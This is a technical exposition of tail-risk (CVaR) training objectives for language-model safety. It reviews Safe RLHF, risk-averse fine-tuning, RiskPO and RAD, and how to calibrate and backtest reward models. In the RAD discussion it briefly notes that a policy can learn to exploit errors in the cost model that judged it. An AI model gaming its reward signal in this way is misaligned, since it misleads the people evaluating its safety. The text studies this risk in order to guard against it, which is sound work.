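A developer can learn the tail average of total harm from next-step predictions by giving the model more inputs. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, Han, Liu and Yu (2025) do this for any risk measure that is the lowest expected value of a convex loss, including the variance and the tail average. For the tail average, the loss is the one in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, where $a$ is a candidate for the quantile.

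Their method fixes $a$ and includes the harm so far in the state. The total harm, and therefore the loss, is known at the end of the task. The value model only has to predict the mean of that final loss, and means are closed. The policy minimizes this mean for each $a$, and an outer search finds the best $a$. In the example with two unlucky steps, the best $a$ is 0 and the predicted mean is 20 × 0.0025 × 100 = 5, which is correct.

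Han and colleagues tested the method on a simulated trading problem with five steps, and measured total costs in 300,000 new simulations:

| Training objective | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.253 | 0.086 |
| Worst 20%, step by step | 0.251 | 0.129 |
| Worst 40%, step by step | 0.224 | 0.101 |
| Worst 20% of total cost | 0.215 | 0.083 |
| Worst 40% of total cost | 0.225 | 0.079 |

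Training on the worst 20% of outcomes at each step barely improved the worst 20% of totals compared with training on the mean. The milder step-by-step objective improved them more, which is consistent with caution compounding when a policy applies it at every step. Tracking the running total avoids this compounding, but the value model has to predict accurately for every combination of state, harm so far and candidate quantile, including combinations that rarely occur in training.

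## Training language models against a tail-risk objective

A language model can learn to avoid rare disasters without a reward model that outputs tail averages. The threshold search that Han and colleagues used for multi-step tasks also works for single responses, and training can adjust the threshold together with the policy. Published methods for language models mostly apply this idea, or something close to it, to the scores of an existing reward model. The tail of those scores can differ greatly from the tail of the harm that follows the responses.

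### Optimizing a threshold alongside the policy

Let $S$ be the harm score that training receives for a sampled response. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, a policy that minimizes the tail average of $S$ at level $\alpha$ solves

$$\min_{\pi,\,a}\;\Big\{a+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(S-a)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Each training step samples responses from the current policy, then updates the policy and the threshold $a$. The policy update makes responses that score above $a$ less likely, in proportion to how far they exceed it. With a threshold of 50, a score of 90 therefore has four times the effect of a score of 60. The threshold rises if more than a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores exceed it, and falls if fewer do. At the 95% level, it would rise if 8 out of 100 scores exceeded it.

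This is consistent with the mixture test, which limits what a network can learn to output for each input. Training here needs only one tail average for the whole policy, which can be estimated from many samples. It also tunes the threshold as a second number.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a small network to set the threshold for each prompt. They prove that training converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy or the threshold gives a first-order improvement. The policy at such a point can still be bad. Suppose training uses realized harm, the threshold is 0, and the policy always gives response B, which has a 2% chance of harm 100. Response A always causes harm 2. Both responses have an expected excess over 0 of 2, so training doesn't push the policy toward A. The threshold stays at 0 because only 2%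 of outcomes exceed it. The average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes remains 40, although switching to A would reduce it to 2. Training escapes only if the policy happens to give A more than about 3% of the time. More than 5% of outcomes then exceed 0, so the threshold rises, and A has the lower expected excess.

Ties can also stop training. If half of a policy's responses have the same bad score of 100, the worst 5% all score 100, so the threshold is also 100 and no response exceeds it. The policy then learns nothing, even from its good responses, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". The chance of avoiding this falls exponentially as the share of tied bad responses grows beyond the share of worst responses used for training.

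### The tail of the scores and the tail of harm

Suppose a policy always gives response B and a reward model correctly scores it at its mean harm, 2. The tail average of the scores is then also 2, while the tail average of realized harm is 40. If B's disaster caused a harm of 99 instead of 100, B's score would be 1.98. A policy trained on these scores would then prefer B to A at every risk level, because each response's score never varies and B's is lower.

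Averaging first can never raise a tail average. Let $X$ be a prompt and response, $Y$ the harm that follows, and $S=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ the reward model's score. For any threshold $a$,

$$(S-a)^+\le\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^+\mid X\big],$$

because the right-hand side is at least $\mathbb{E}[Y-a\mid X]=S-a$ and is never negative. Averaging over prompts and responses gives

$$a+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(S-a)^+]}{1-\alpha}\;\le\;a+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^+]}{1-\alpha}.$$

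Since this holds for every $a$, the minimum of the left side is at most the minimum of the right side. These minima are the tail averages of the scores and of realized harm, respectively.

The gap depends on where the risk comes from. If a policy gives A 98% of the time and otherwise gives a response that always causes harm 100, the scores and the harms have the same 95% tail average, 41.2, so a tail objective on scores works well. The gap is largest when one response can have very different consequences, as with B. If harm is never negative, setting $a=0$ in the formula shows that the 95% tail average of harm is at most 20 times the mean. The tail average of the scores is at least the mean, so it is too low by a factor of at most 20, and by exactly 20 for B.

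Computing a tail average separately for each prompt hides risk in a similar way. Suppose 1% of prompts always lead to a harm of 100 and the rest lead to no harm. Each prompt's tail average then equals its fixed harm, and the mean across prompts is 1. But the average over the worst 5% of all outcomes is 0.01 × 100/0.05 = 20. Liu and colleagues average over prompts in this way, while some other methods pool responses to different prompts before selecting the worst.

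### Expected cost in Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) first required every response to have a harm score, which they call its "cost", of at most 0. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. Training subtracts a multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness reward, and increases the multiple whenever the average harm score is above the limit.

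Crowdworkers labelled each response harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm, and also compared pairs of responses. The cost model learns from both. If $c$ is the cost and $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, the loss for a label is $-\log\sigma(s\,c)$. Trained on this loss alone, $c$ would estimate the log-odds that a crowdworker would call the response harmful. Such a score measures how clearly a response is harmful, not how much harm it would cause.

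Averaging log-odds also allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones. If half of the responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 8, the average is −1, which satisfies a limit of 0. Yet crowdworkers would label nearly all of the responses with a cost of 8 harmful. Converting each cost to the probability $\sigma(c)$ before averaging would give the expected share of harmful responses, here about 50%.

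The method nevertheless worked well in the original experiment. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of LLaMA 7B, in three rounds. From the second round, they added prompts that had elicited harmful responses from the previous model. On their own test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human comparisons also rated the final model more helpful than the original. Harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, so the human comparisons used to train the cost model added useful information. The percentages don't measure how severe the remaining harmful responses were.

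*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. It proposes a version that meets the limit with a chosen probability. This protects against errors in estimating the average from a finite sample, but the limit still applies only to the average.

### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

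In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train a model on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. They first fine-tune it on good examples, then train on whole batches, and then gradually drop the higher-scoring responses. This lets the model learn from successful responses before it concentrates on failures.

They tested GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, on three tasks. It had to complete movie reviews positively, and to continue comments from the Jigsaw dataset and web text from RealToxicityPrompts without toxic language. The judges were automatic classifiers of sentiment and toxicity. In the table, the sign of the scores is reversed so that lower is better:

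| Model | Reviews: negativity | Jigsaw: toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.61 | −0.35 | −1.66 |
| Fine-tuned on good examples | 2.47 | −0.53 | −1.15 |
| Quark | 2.01 | −1.52 | −2.59 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 1.16 | −1.69 | −2.56 |
| Risk-averse | 0.44 | −2.06 | −2.83 |

The comparison included Quark, a method for unlearning unwanted behavior, applied to a larger version of GPT-2. The risk-averse policy had the best score on all three tasks. The evidence is weaker on movie reviews because scores varied more among the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for standard reinforcement learning and 0.51 for the risk-averse method, compared with less than 0.1 on the toxicity tasks. In a single run with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the risk-averse method also did better on reviews, at 1.11 compared with 1.51.

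These figures are averages over the prompts that were most negative or toxic to begin with, so they show that the method handles difficult prompts better. They don't measure how often an ordinary prompt gets a rare, terrible response, which is a different tail risk.

Liu and colleagues use this method as their main baseline. It needs a new policy for each risk level, whereas their policy takes the level as an input, so a medical service could choose a stricter setting than a creative-writing tool. They trained it on the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of responses, then tested it on the levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and the conditioning added about 1% more. The table gives the average cost of the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses on a safety task with 19 categories of harm, according to a cost model from the Safe RLHF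 project. Lower is better:

| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Starting model with the risk level in its prompt | −0.98 | −1.63 |
| Chaudhary's method, trained on the worst 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 |
| Chaudhary's method, trained on the worst 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 |
| Chaudhary's method, trained on the tested level | −8.58 | −9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned policy | −8.54 | −9.19 |

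The single policy performed nearly as well as policies trained separately for each level. When Liu and colleagues trained their method separately at each level, it beat Chaudhary's in most cases, which suggests that a learned threshold works better than simply selecting the worst responses.

A separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, also rated the responses for safety. On the safety task, it preferred the separately trained policies to the single policy in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons, so the single policy is more convenient but did slightly worse in these ratings. The ratings cover responses in general and don't isolate the worst ones. Liu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which people score several responses to each prompt and the evaluation averages the worst scores.

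On the safety task, the policy trained on the worst 10% scored better than the one trained on the worst 90%, even when each was judged on its worst 80% of responses. Extra caution therefore didn't worsen the cost model's scores, but those scores don't measure helpfulness. On movie reviews, where the score measures success at the task itself, the policy trained on the worst 10% did worse. It averaged a positive-sentiment probability of 0.79 over its worst 80% of responses, compared with 0.89 for the policy trained on the worst 90%.

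### Tail objectives for reasoning

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tail objective to improve a model's mathematical ability rather than its safety. The reward is a pass/fail check of the final answer, so the score is the outcome itself and no information about risk is lost through averaging.

Pass/fail outcomes work poorly for tail training because they produce ties. If a model fails more than 20% of the time, its worst 20% of answers are all failures with the same score. Ren and colleagues therefore group five questions into a bundle and score each bundle from 0 to 5. The objective gives extra weight to the worst 20% of bundles, normal weight to the next 60% and none to the best 20%. During training, two thresholds track the 20th and 80th percentiles of bundle scores, much as the single threshold does in the tail-average formula.

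The bundles also address a weakness of GRPO, a standard method that compares each answer with others to the same question. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that question. In a bundle, those wrong answers still affect training because the answers to other questions make the bundle scores differ.

Ren and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. Across six difficult mathematics benchmarks, RiskPO solved an average of 46.65% of problems, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. About 60% of the gain over DAPO comes from two 30-problem competition tests. RiskPO solved one more problem than DAPO on one test and two more on the other. The gains on easier mathematics and on coding were about one percentage point or less.

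On the easier mathematics tests, accuracy fell from 68.25% to 65.80% without bundles. A version that emphasized the best bundles instead of the worst improved faster at first and then stalled. Ren and colleagues attribute the stall to a lack of exploration, since a policy that concentrates on what it already does well soon stops trying other solutions. These results support using tail objectives to direct training toward hard problems, but they provide little evidence about rare harms because the failures here were common.

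### Improving the whole cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* proposes RAD, which compares a policy's costs with those of its starting model at every quantile. If the policy's cost is at least as low at every level, its cost distribution is better by a standard called *first-order stochastic dominance*. The policy then has a tail average that is at least as low, whatever the level. RAD turns this into the constraint

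$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{start}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)^+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile level $q$ and $w$ sets how much each level counts. The experiments used $\kappa=10$. Equal weights focus on average cost, and putting all the weight on the top 10% of levels focuses on the 90% tail average.

The constraint counts improvements but not deteriorations, so a policy can satisfy it even if its tail average gets worse. Suppose the starting model always has a cost of 0, and the new policy has a cost of −20 in 95% of cases and 100 in the other 5%. Between the 90% and 95% levels, the new policy's cost is lower by 20. With a weight of 10, this range contributes 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10, which satisfies the tail-average version of the constraint. Yet the 90% tail average has risen from 0 to 40. The paper's guarantee therefore requires that the policy isn't worse at any weighted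 level, which the researchers say is typically close to true by the end of training.

RAD's training update also approximates how quantiles change. The exact change requires dividing by the density of costs at the quantile, but that density is unknown, so RAD skips the division. Because the density is usually low far out in the tail, this gives rare high costs less influence than they should have.

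The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using reward and cost models based on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They ran each method with three random seeds. The training cost model judged the share of safe responses on BeaverTails prompts. For a separate test on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini compared each policy's answers with those of Safe RLHF:

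| Policy | Safe according to the training cost model | HarmBench: safer than Safe RLHF | Tie | Less safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, 90% quantile | 0.88 | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, 90% tail average | 0.97 | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 0.96 | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| Starting model | 0.55 | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

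The tail-average version did clearly better in the first column, but the cost model that judged the responses had also been used to train the policies, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would also score well. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, the difference was much smaller. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, and the margin between wins and losses was 3.7 percentage points, while each rate had a standard deviation of about 7 points across seeds. The exponential weights, which also emphasize high costs, had a somewhat clearer advantage. Safe RLHF and all versions of RAD were far safer than the starting model.

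The tail-average version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, as scored by the cost model, which is the trade-off a tail objective is meant to make. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF, as scored by the training reward model. The versions with equal and exponential weights lost little or no helpfulness.

### What a focus on the tail costs

A tail objective is most useful when rare, severe harms matter more than their effect on the average suggests. It stops a policy from offsetting a few terrible responses with many slightly better ones. But with a 95% tail average, only about three responses in a batch of 64 contribute directly to reducing harm, so the gradient estimate is noisy. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second objective that improves the quantile, so that good samples also contribute.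 This made learning much more efficient in the paper's reinforcement-learning tests.

Bad samples become rarer as training succeeds, even under ordinary objectives. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that training directly corrects a harmful response only if the policy samples it. They train a second language model to produce bad responses that are fairly likely under the current policy. They then train the policy to lower the probability of those responses, alongside ordinary training on average reward.

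Their method has a close link to entropic risk. The second model tries to sample from a distribution $\sigma$ proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\gamma S}$, where $S$ is the harm score. Differentiating with respect to the policy's weights gives

$$\nabla\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\gamma S}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the correction that Zhao and colleagues apply, and the left-hand side is the gradient of $\gamma$ times the entropic risk of the scores. With perfect sampling, their method would therefore minimize the average score plus a multiple of the scores' entropic risk.

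In a small test, Zhao and colleagues had a policy based on DistilGPT2 complete the phrase "This man is a" with only two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word or similar term. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then made almost no further progress. The new method reduced it much further with nearly the same average reward. Given the same total number of samples, it made half as many policy updates as the others.

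More bad samples don't help if the reward model is wrong about which responses are bad. Such mistakes matter more as the policy becomes safer. Dai and colleagues' third-round cost model classified 85.88% of test responses correctly, and 2.45% of the final policy's responses were harmful. If the model were equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, it would flag about 21 harmful and 138 harmless responses among 1,000 of the policy's responses, so only 13% of those flagged would be harmful.

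A tail objective trains mainly on the responses that the cost model flags. Unless the harmful ones get the highest cost scores, the policy mostly learns to avoid harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, which can make it less helpful. The three or four harmful responses that the cost model misses fall outside the tail, so training doesn't correct them directly. An ensemble penalty doesn't help if the reward models share these errors.

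Liu and colleagues also note that there is no standard way to choose the risk level. Energy planners typically consider the worst 10% down to the worst 1%. For a language model, a stricter level leaves fewer samples to learn from and makes training depend more on the most extreme scores, which are the rarest in the reward model's training data.

### Matching the reward model to the safety objective

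A developer who wants to limit realized harm can choose what the reward model reports to suit the limit:

| What the developer limits | Report for each response | Loss on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | mean | squared error |
| Probability of harm above $t$ | probability of exceeding $t$ | cross-entropy |
| Tail average over all of a policy's outcomes | expected excess over $a$ and probability of exceeding $a$ | squared error and cross-entropy |
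| Tail average of each response separately | quantile and tail average | joint loss |
| Worst case | upper endpoint | none |

Like expected disutilities, the first two quantities average correctly across responses, so a standard policy update can minimize either reported value directly.

A model that outputs each response's quantile and tail average doesn't provide enough information to calculate the tail average of all outcomes. Compare B with a response that causes harm 40 with probability 0.05 and no harm otherwise. Both have a 95% quantile of 0 and a 95% tail average of 40. Now suppose a policy gives one of them half of the time and otherwise gives a response that always causes harm 40. The policy's tail average is 52 with B and 40 with the other response. The individual quantiles and tail averages are the same in both cases, so no formula can recover the policy's tail average from them.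 The example with B also shows that a policy's tail average can exceed 40 even if every response's tail average is capped at 40.

The expected excess over a threshold $a$ solves this problem because it does average across responses. For a fixed $a$, a reward model can learn it by minimizing squared error against $(y-a)^+$. At $a=2$, the expected excess is 0 for A and 0.02 × 98 = 1.96 for B, so training now favors A even though their mean harms are equal. The probability of exceeding $a$ determines which way to move the threshold. Since the threshold changes during training, the reward model should take $a$ as an input and be trained on many values of it. A model that predicts the whole distribution of harm could also provide both quantities, if its tail is accurate.

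If outcomes arrive quickly, as when an agent runs code in a sandbox, the developer can skip the reward model and apply the threshold method to the harms that occur. This removes the gap between scores and outcomes, but B's disaster still occurs in only one of 50 samples.

There is no suitable report for worst-case harm. The constraint that Dai and colleagues wrote down first, a cost of at most 0 for every response, does not limit it. Even with a cost model that perfectly predicted mean harm, the constraint would limit only the highest mean harm among responses, and any response could still lead to an outcome far above that mean.

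## Checking a reported risk against what happened

A developer who trains a reward model to report a mean or a tail average still has to check whether the reports are right. One check, *calibration*, tests whether one model's reports match the outcomes on average. The other check compares two models by their average loss on the same outcomes. Banks and their regulators argued for years over which check requires an elicitable quantity.

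### Calibration and comparison

A calibration check averages an identification function $V(r,y)$ of the report $r$ and the outcome $y$. This function has expected value zero when the report is correct. For the mean, $V=r-y$, so reports and outcomes should have the same average. For a 95% quantile, about 5% of outcomes should exceed the reports.

A model can pass this check and still be wrong about every response. Suppose half of the responses have a mean harm of 0 and half have a mean harm of 4. A model that reports 2 for all of them is calibrated on average. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, therefore define a stricter standard, conditional calibration, under which $V$ must average zero given everything known at the time of the report. They test it by multiplying $V$ by quantities known in advance and checking that the products also average zero. In the example,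 multiplying $V$ by an indicator for one type of response would reveal the error, since $V$ averages 2 for one type and −2 for the other. In their simulation of daily financial losses, some forecasting methods assumed the wrong distribution, yet losses exceeded the 99% quantile they forecast almost exactly 1% of the time.

Average loss does separate the two models in this example. A model that reports 0 and 4 has an expected squared error 4 lower than one that always reports 2. But an average loss alone doesn't show how good a model is, because the lowest possible loss depends on how much the outcomes vary. The lowest possible expected squared error is 0 for response A, which always causes harm 2, and 196 for response B, which has a 2% chance of harm 100. An average loss of 196 could therefore come from a perfect model or a poor one.

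### The dispute over expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the usual name in finance for the tail average. When Gneiting proved that it isn't elicitable, many people concluded that nobody could *backtest* it, or check forecasts of it against later losses. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed basing capital requirements on the tail average but kept the quantile for backtesting. According to *General properties of backtestable statistics* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2017), insurance supervisors chose the quantile for their own capital standard partly because the tail average had no backtest.

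Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, argued that elicitability matters for choosing between models but not for testing one model. Even for quantiles, regulators count how often losses exceed the forecast and don't use the pinball loss. The paper proposes three tests of the tail average. For harms $y_t$, reported quantiles $a_t$ and reported tail averages $r_t$, one of them computes

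$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{y_t\,\mathbf{1}\{y_t>a_t\}}{(1-\alpha)\,r_t},$$

which has an expected value of 1 if the reports are correct. With 250 days and a level of 97.5%, a correct model exceeds about 1.7 only 5% of the time, unless tails are extremely heavy. In one simulation the true tail average was 22% higher than reported. This test caught the error 52% of the time, compared with 37% for counting losses above the 99% quantile.

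Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, accepted that testing a single model doesn't require elicitability, but objected that such a test can't show that a bank's model is better than a simple alternative. They simulated outcomes whose mean changes every day, with one forecaster who knows each day's mean and another who knows only the long-run distribution. Both forecasters are correct given what they know, so calibration tests tend to accept the uninformed one too. When compared using a joint loss for the quantile and tail average, the informed forecaster was significantly better in 87% of 10,000 simulated 250-day periods.

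The two checks can also place the burden of proof differently. In a calibration test, a model passes unless the data show that it is wrong, so a small sample makes it easier for a wrong model to pass. Fissler and colleagues suggest that a bank should instead have to show that its model beats a standard one. Under their scheme, which Nolde and Ziegel develop, a model is rated green if it is significantly better than the standard, red if it is significantly worse, and yellow otherwise. A reward model tested on data with few disasters would often pass a calibration test for lack of evidence, but under this scheme it would be rated yellow.

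Acerbi and Szekely later conceded part of the point. They define a quantity as strictly backtestable if it has an identification function that involves no other quantity and whose expected value always rises with the report. This implies elicitability, so the variance and the tail average don't qualify. But both have a one-sided substitute. For the tail average of harm, it is the average of

$$r-a-\frac{(y-a)^+}{1-\alpha}.$$

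By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the expected value of the part subtracted from $r$ is at least the true tail average, whatever quantile $a$ the model reports. So if the reported tail average is too low, the difference is negative on average, and a wrong quantile can only make it more negative.

The 2014 test lacks this protection. Suppose a response causes harm 100 with probability 0.02, harm 30 with probability 0.03 and no harm otherwise. Its 95% tail average is 58. A reported quantile of 35 and tail average of 40 would pass the 2014 test, because only the harms of 100 exceed 35 and 0.02 × 100/0.05 = 40. The newer test gives 40 − 61 = −21 and detects the error. It can still miss a tail average that is too high, though for safety this is better than missing one that is too low. For response B, a reported quantile of 10 and tail average of 46 give zero, although the true tail average is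 40.

The newer test also roughly estimates the size of an error, which counting can't do. If 10% of outcomes exceed a reported 95% quantile, the report is too low, but the true quantile could be slightly higher or a million times higher. An exact test is easier with counting, though, because the number of exceedances follows a known binomial distribution when the model's quantiles are correct. An exact test of the tail average needs the model's whole predicted distribution, which a reward model with two outputs doesn't provide. Its developer has to rely on large-sample approximations, which are poor when a few disasters dominate the average.

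### Calibration across overlapping groups

A model can be calibrated overall and still understate the harm of medical answers. *Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced for means in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a list. The groups can overlap, as medical prompts and Spanish prompts do. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) extends the idea to other quantities. Within each group, the quantity computed from the pooled outcomes of all responses with the same reported value must equal that value.

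For some quantities, such as variance, a perfect model can fail this calibration requirement. Suppose the harm is always 0 in one case and always 10 in another. A perfect model reports a variance of 0 for each case, but an even mix of outcomes from the two has a variance of 25. A model that reports 25 for both cases is calibrated, even though it is wrong about each one.

Calibration pools responses that share a report, so this is the mixture test again. Under the same conditions on the quantity and the outcome distributions as Steinwart and colleagues, Noarov and Roth prove that a perfect model is calibrated on every dataset in a broad class exactly when the quantity is elicitable. The class must include every dataset with only two distinct inputs, since two inputs are enough to build a counterexample like the one above.

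For elicitable quantities, they also give an algorithm that corrects an existing model:

1. Find a group and a reported value for which the average of $V$ is far from zero, giving larger sets of responses more weight.
2. Change the report for those responses to the value, on a grid of $m$ values, that brings the average of $V$ closest to zero.
3. Repeat until no large errors remain.

Each correction lowers the average loss, which can't fall forever, so the process ends. The proof assumes that the average of $V$ rises strictly with the report, but not too steeply. The number of corrections is at most proportional to $m^2$, and the remaining squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. The guarantee is weakest for rare kinds of prompt, because a group with 1% of the prompts can have 100 times as much squared error as the whole dataset.

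A developer can check the reported variance against outcomes when the model also reports the mean. If the developer pools only responses with the same reported mean and variance, and the means are correct, the pooled variance is the average of the separate variances. The responses with certain harms of 0 and 10 then fall into different pools. The algorithm for this case alternates between correcting the means among responses with the same reported variance and correcting the variances among responses with the same reported mean. It also assumes that a small error in the mean causes only a small error in the check on the variance. Noarov and Roth show that the same approach works for a tail average and its quantile.

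### When valid losses rank models differently

Any loss that elicits the mean is lowest for a perfect model, but two such losses can disagree about which of two imperfect models is better. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all such losses rank two models the same way if both models have the correct form, neither contains estimation error, and one uses all the information the other uses. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. When Patton compared US inflation forecasts using squared error, Federal Reserve staff beat professional forecasters, who beat consumers. Losses that penalized errors in one direction more heavily changed the order. Trained reward models always contain estimation error, so their ranking can also depend on the loss.

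Suppose half of the responses have a mean harm of 1 and half have a mean harm of 100. For these two groups, Model P reports 1 and 80, and Model Q reports 5 and 100. The table compares squared error with the ratio loss $y/r+\log r$, which also elicits the mean when reports are positive. The last two rows give the resulting harm if refusing to answer causes a fixed harm and the developer refuses whenever the reported harm is higher.

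| Average excess over a perfect model | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 200 | 8 |
| Ratio loss | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Harm, if a refusal costs 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Harm, if a refusal costs 90 | 5 | 0 |

If the penalty for a refusal is 3, Q wrongly refuses the mild responses, which adds 2 units of harm for half the prompts. If the penalty is 90, P wrongly allows the severe responses, which adds 10 units for the other half.

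The disagreement arises because the two losses weight decision thresholds differently. Werner Ehm and colleagues showed in 2016 that every loss minimized in expectation by reporting the mean is a weighted combination of losses at individual thresholds. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, whereas the ratio loss weights a threshold $\theta$ by $1/\theta^2$ and so gives little weight to high thresholds, where harm is severe. A developer who knows roughly which reported values would change the decision can choose a loss that puts most of its weight near those values.

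Squared error gives severe harm more weight, but it is noisy. In about 40% of samples of 100 outcomes of response B, a model that reports 0 does at least as well on squared error as one that correctly reports 2. Nolde and Ziegel favor losses that rank forecasts the same way whatever the unit of measurement. Among these, they point to losses like the ratio loss, for which the difference between two forecasts' losses doesn't depend on the unit either. Such losses work better with heavy-tailed data, and in earlier work on volatility forecasts they were best at detecting real differences between forecasts.

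Patton recommends telling forecasters in advance the exact loss that will be used, not only the quantity to forecast. In a safety evaluation, this also stops a developer from picking the loss under which a favored model wins. Another option is to require *dominance*, which *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) describes as doing better under every valid loss. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) provides tests for dominance. But dominance is a demanding standard, and Nolde and Ziegel note that Ehm and colleagues almost never found it in real data. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2020) develops tests that cover a range of losses. A developer could apply these tests to the range of thresholds that might matter.

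### Missing outcomes

Both checks assume that the responses with observed outcomes are a fair sample of all responses. In deployment, the reward model's scores influence which responses users receive, and nobody observes what would have happened if users had received the rejected ones.

A new response, G, causes harm 100 with probability 0.01 and no harm otherwise, so its mean harm is 1 and its variance is 99. The system gives whichever of responses A and G has the lower reported mean, and the developer then computes squared error on the outcome.

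| Report for A | Report for G | Response given | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (correct) | G | 99 |
| 2 | 10 (wrong) | A | 0 |

The wrong report has the lower loss because it keeps the unpredictable response out of the data. Squared error no longer elicits the mean here, although the formula is unchanged. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes wouldn't push the report for G up to 10, but it would never correct a report that started there. A developer who chose the version with the lower average loss in deployment would pick the wrong one. The wrong version also passes a calibration check, because the check uses only A's outcomes.

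Most of the errors that remain uncorrected are overestimates of harm. If a model understates a response's harm, users receive the response and its outcomes eventually lead to a corrected report, though for rare disasters this may happen only after someone has been hurt.

### Random selection and reweighting

Research on decision markets, in which experts predict the effects of several options before someone chooses one, offers a remedy. The system picks response $i$ at random with a known probability $\pi_i>0$, and the developer divides the loss on its outcome by $\pi_i$. The expected total is then

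$$\sum_i \pi_i\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_i}\,\mathbb{E}\,L(r_i,Y_i)=\sum_i\mathbb{E}\,L(r_i,Y_i).$$

The probabilities cancel, even if they depend on the reports, so each report again has its correct value as the only minimum.

Suppose the system gives the response with the lower reported harm 95% of the time and the other response 5% of the time. With reweighting, the correct reports have an expected loss of 99, and the wrong ones have 180 (99 + 9²). Random selection isn't enough without reweighting, because the correct reports would have an expected loss of about 94 (0.95 × 99) and the wrong ones only 9 (0.05 × 180).

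Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues proved in 2011 that decision markets need this kind of randomness, because forecasters have a strict incentive to predict accurately only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The chance can be as small as the decision maker likes, but small probabilities produce large weights. If the system gives G once in 1,000 prompts, each outcome of G counts 1,000 times, and the average loss becomes very noisy.

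Language models already choose responses at random with known probabilities, but the probability of a particular long answer is usually too small for reweighting, which divides by it. Reweighting is more practical when the system chooses among a few candidates or decides whether to answer or refuse.

The more serious limit is that people may get hurt. Lowering the probability of a dangerous response slows the learning but doesn't reduce the number of disasters needed to estimate its risk. If the developer refuses to try the response, reweighting can't replace the missing outcomes. The reported risk then has to come from a sandbox, a simulation, expert judgement or the outcomes of similar responses. Each of these adds an assumption that the developer can't check with deployment data.

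### Reports that change the outcome

A report can also change the harm it describes if readers treat it as a warning and take more care. Suppose the mean harm is 10 without a warning, and each unit of reported harm lowers it by 0.5. A report $r$ then matches the resulting mean harm only if $r=10-0.5r$, which gives about 6.7. A developer who starts with a report of 0 and retrains after each round gets reports of 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching 6.7. If each unit instead lowered the mean harm by 1.5, down to a minimum of 0, the matching report would be 4, but the developer's reports would alternate between 10 and 0 and never reach it.

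Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem *performative prediction* in 2020. They proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. With squared error in this example, the second condition holds if actual harm changes by less than one unit for each unit change in reported harm. Retraining then settles on a report that is accurate for the conditions it creates, but that report doesn't show how harmful the response would be without the warning.

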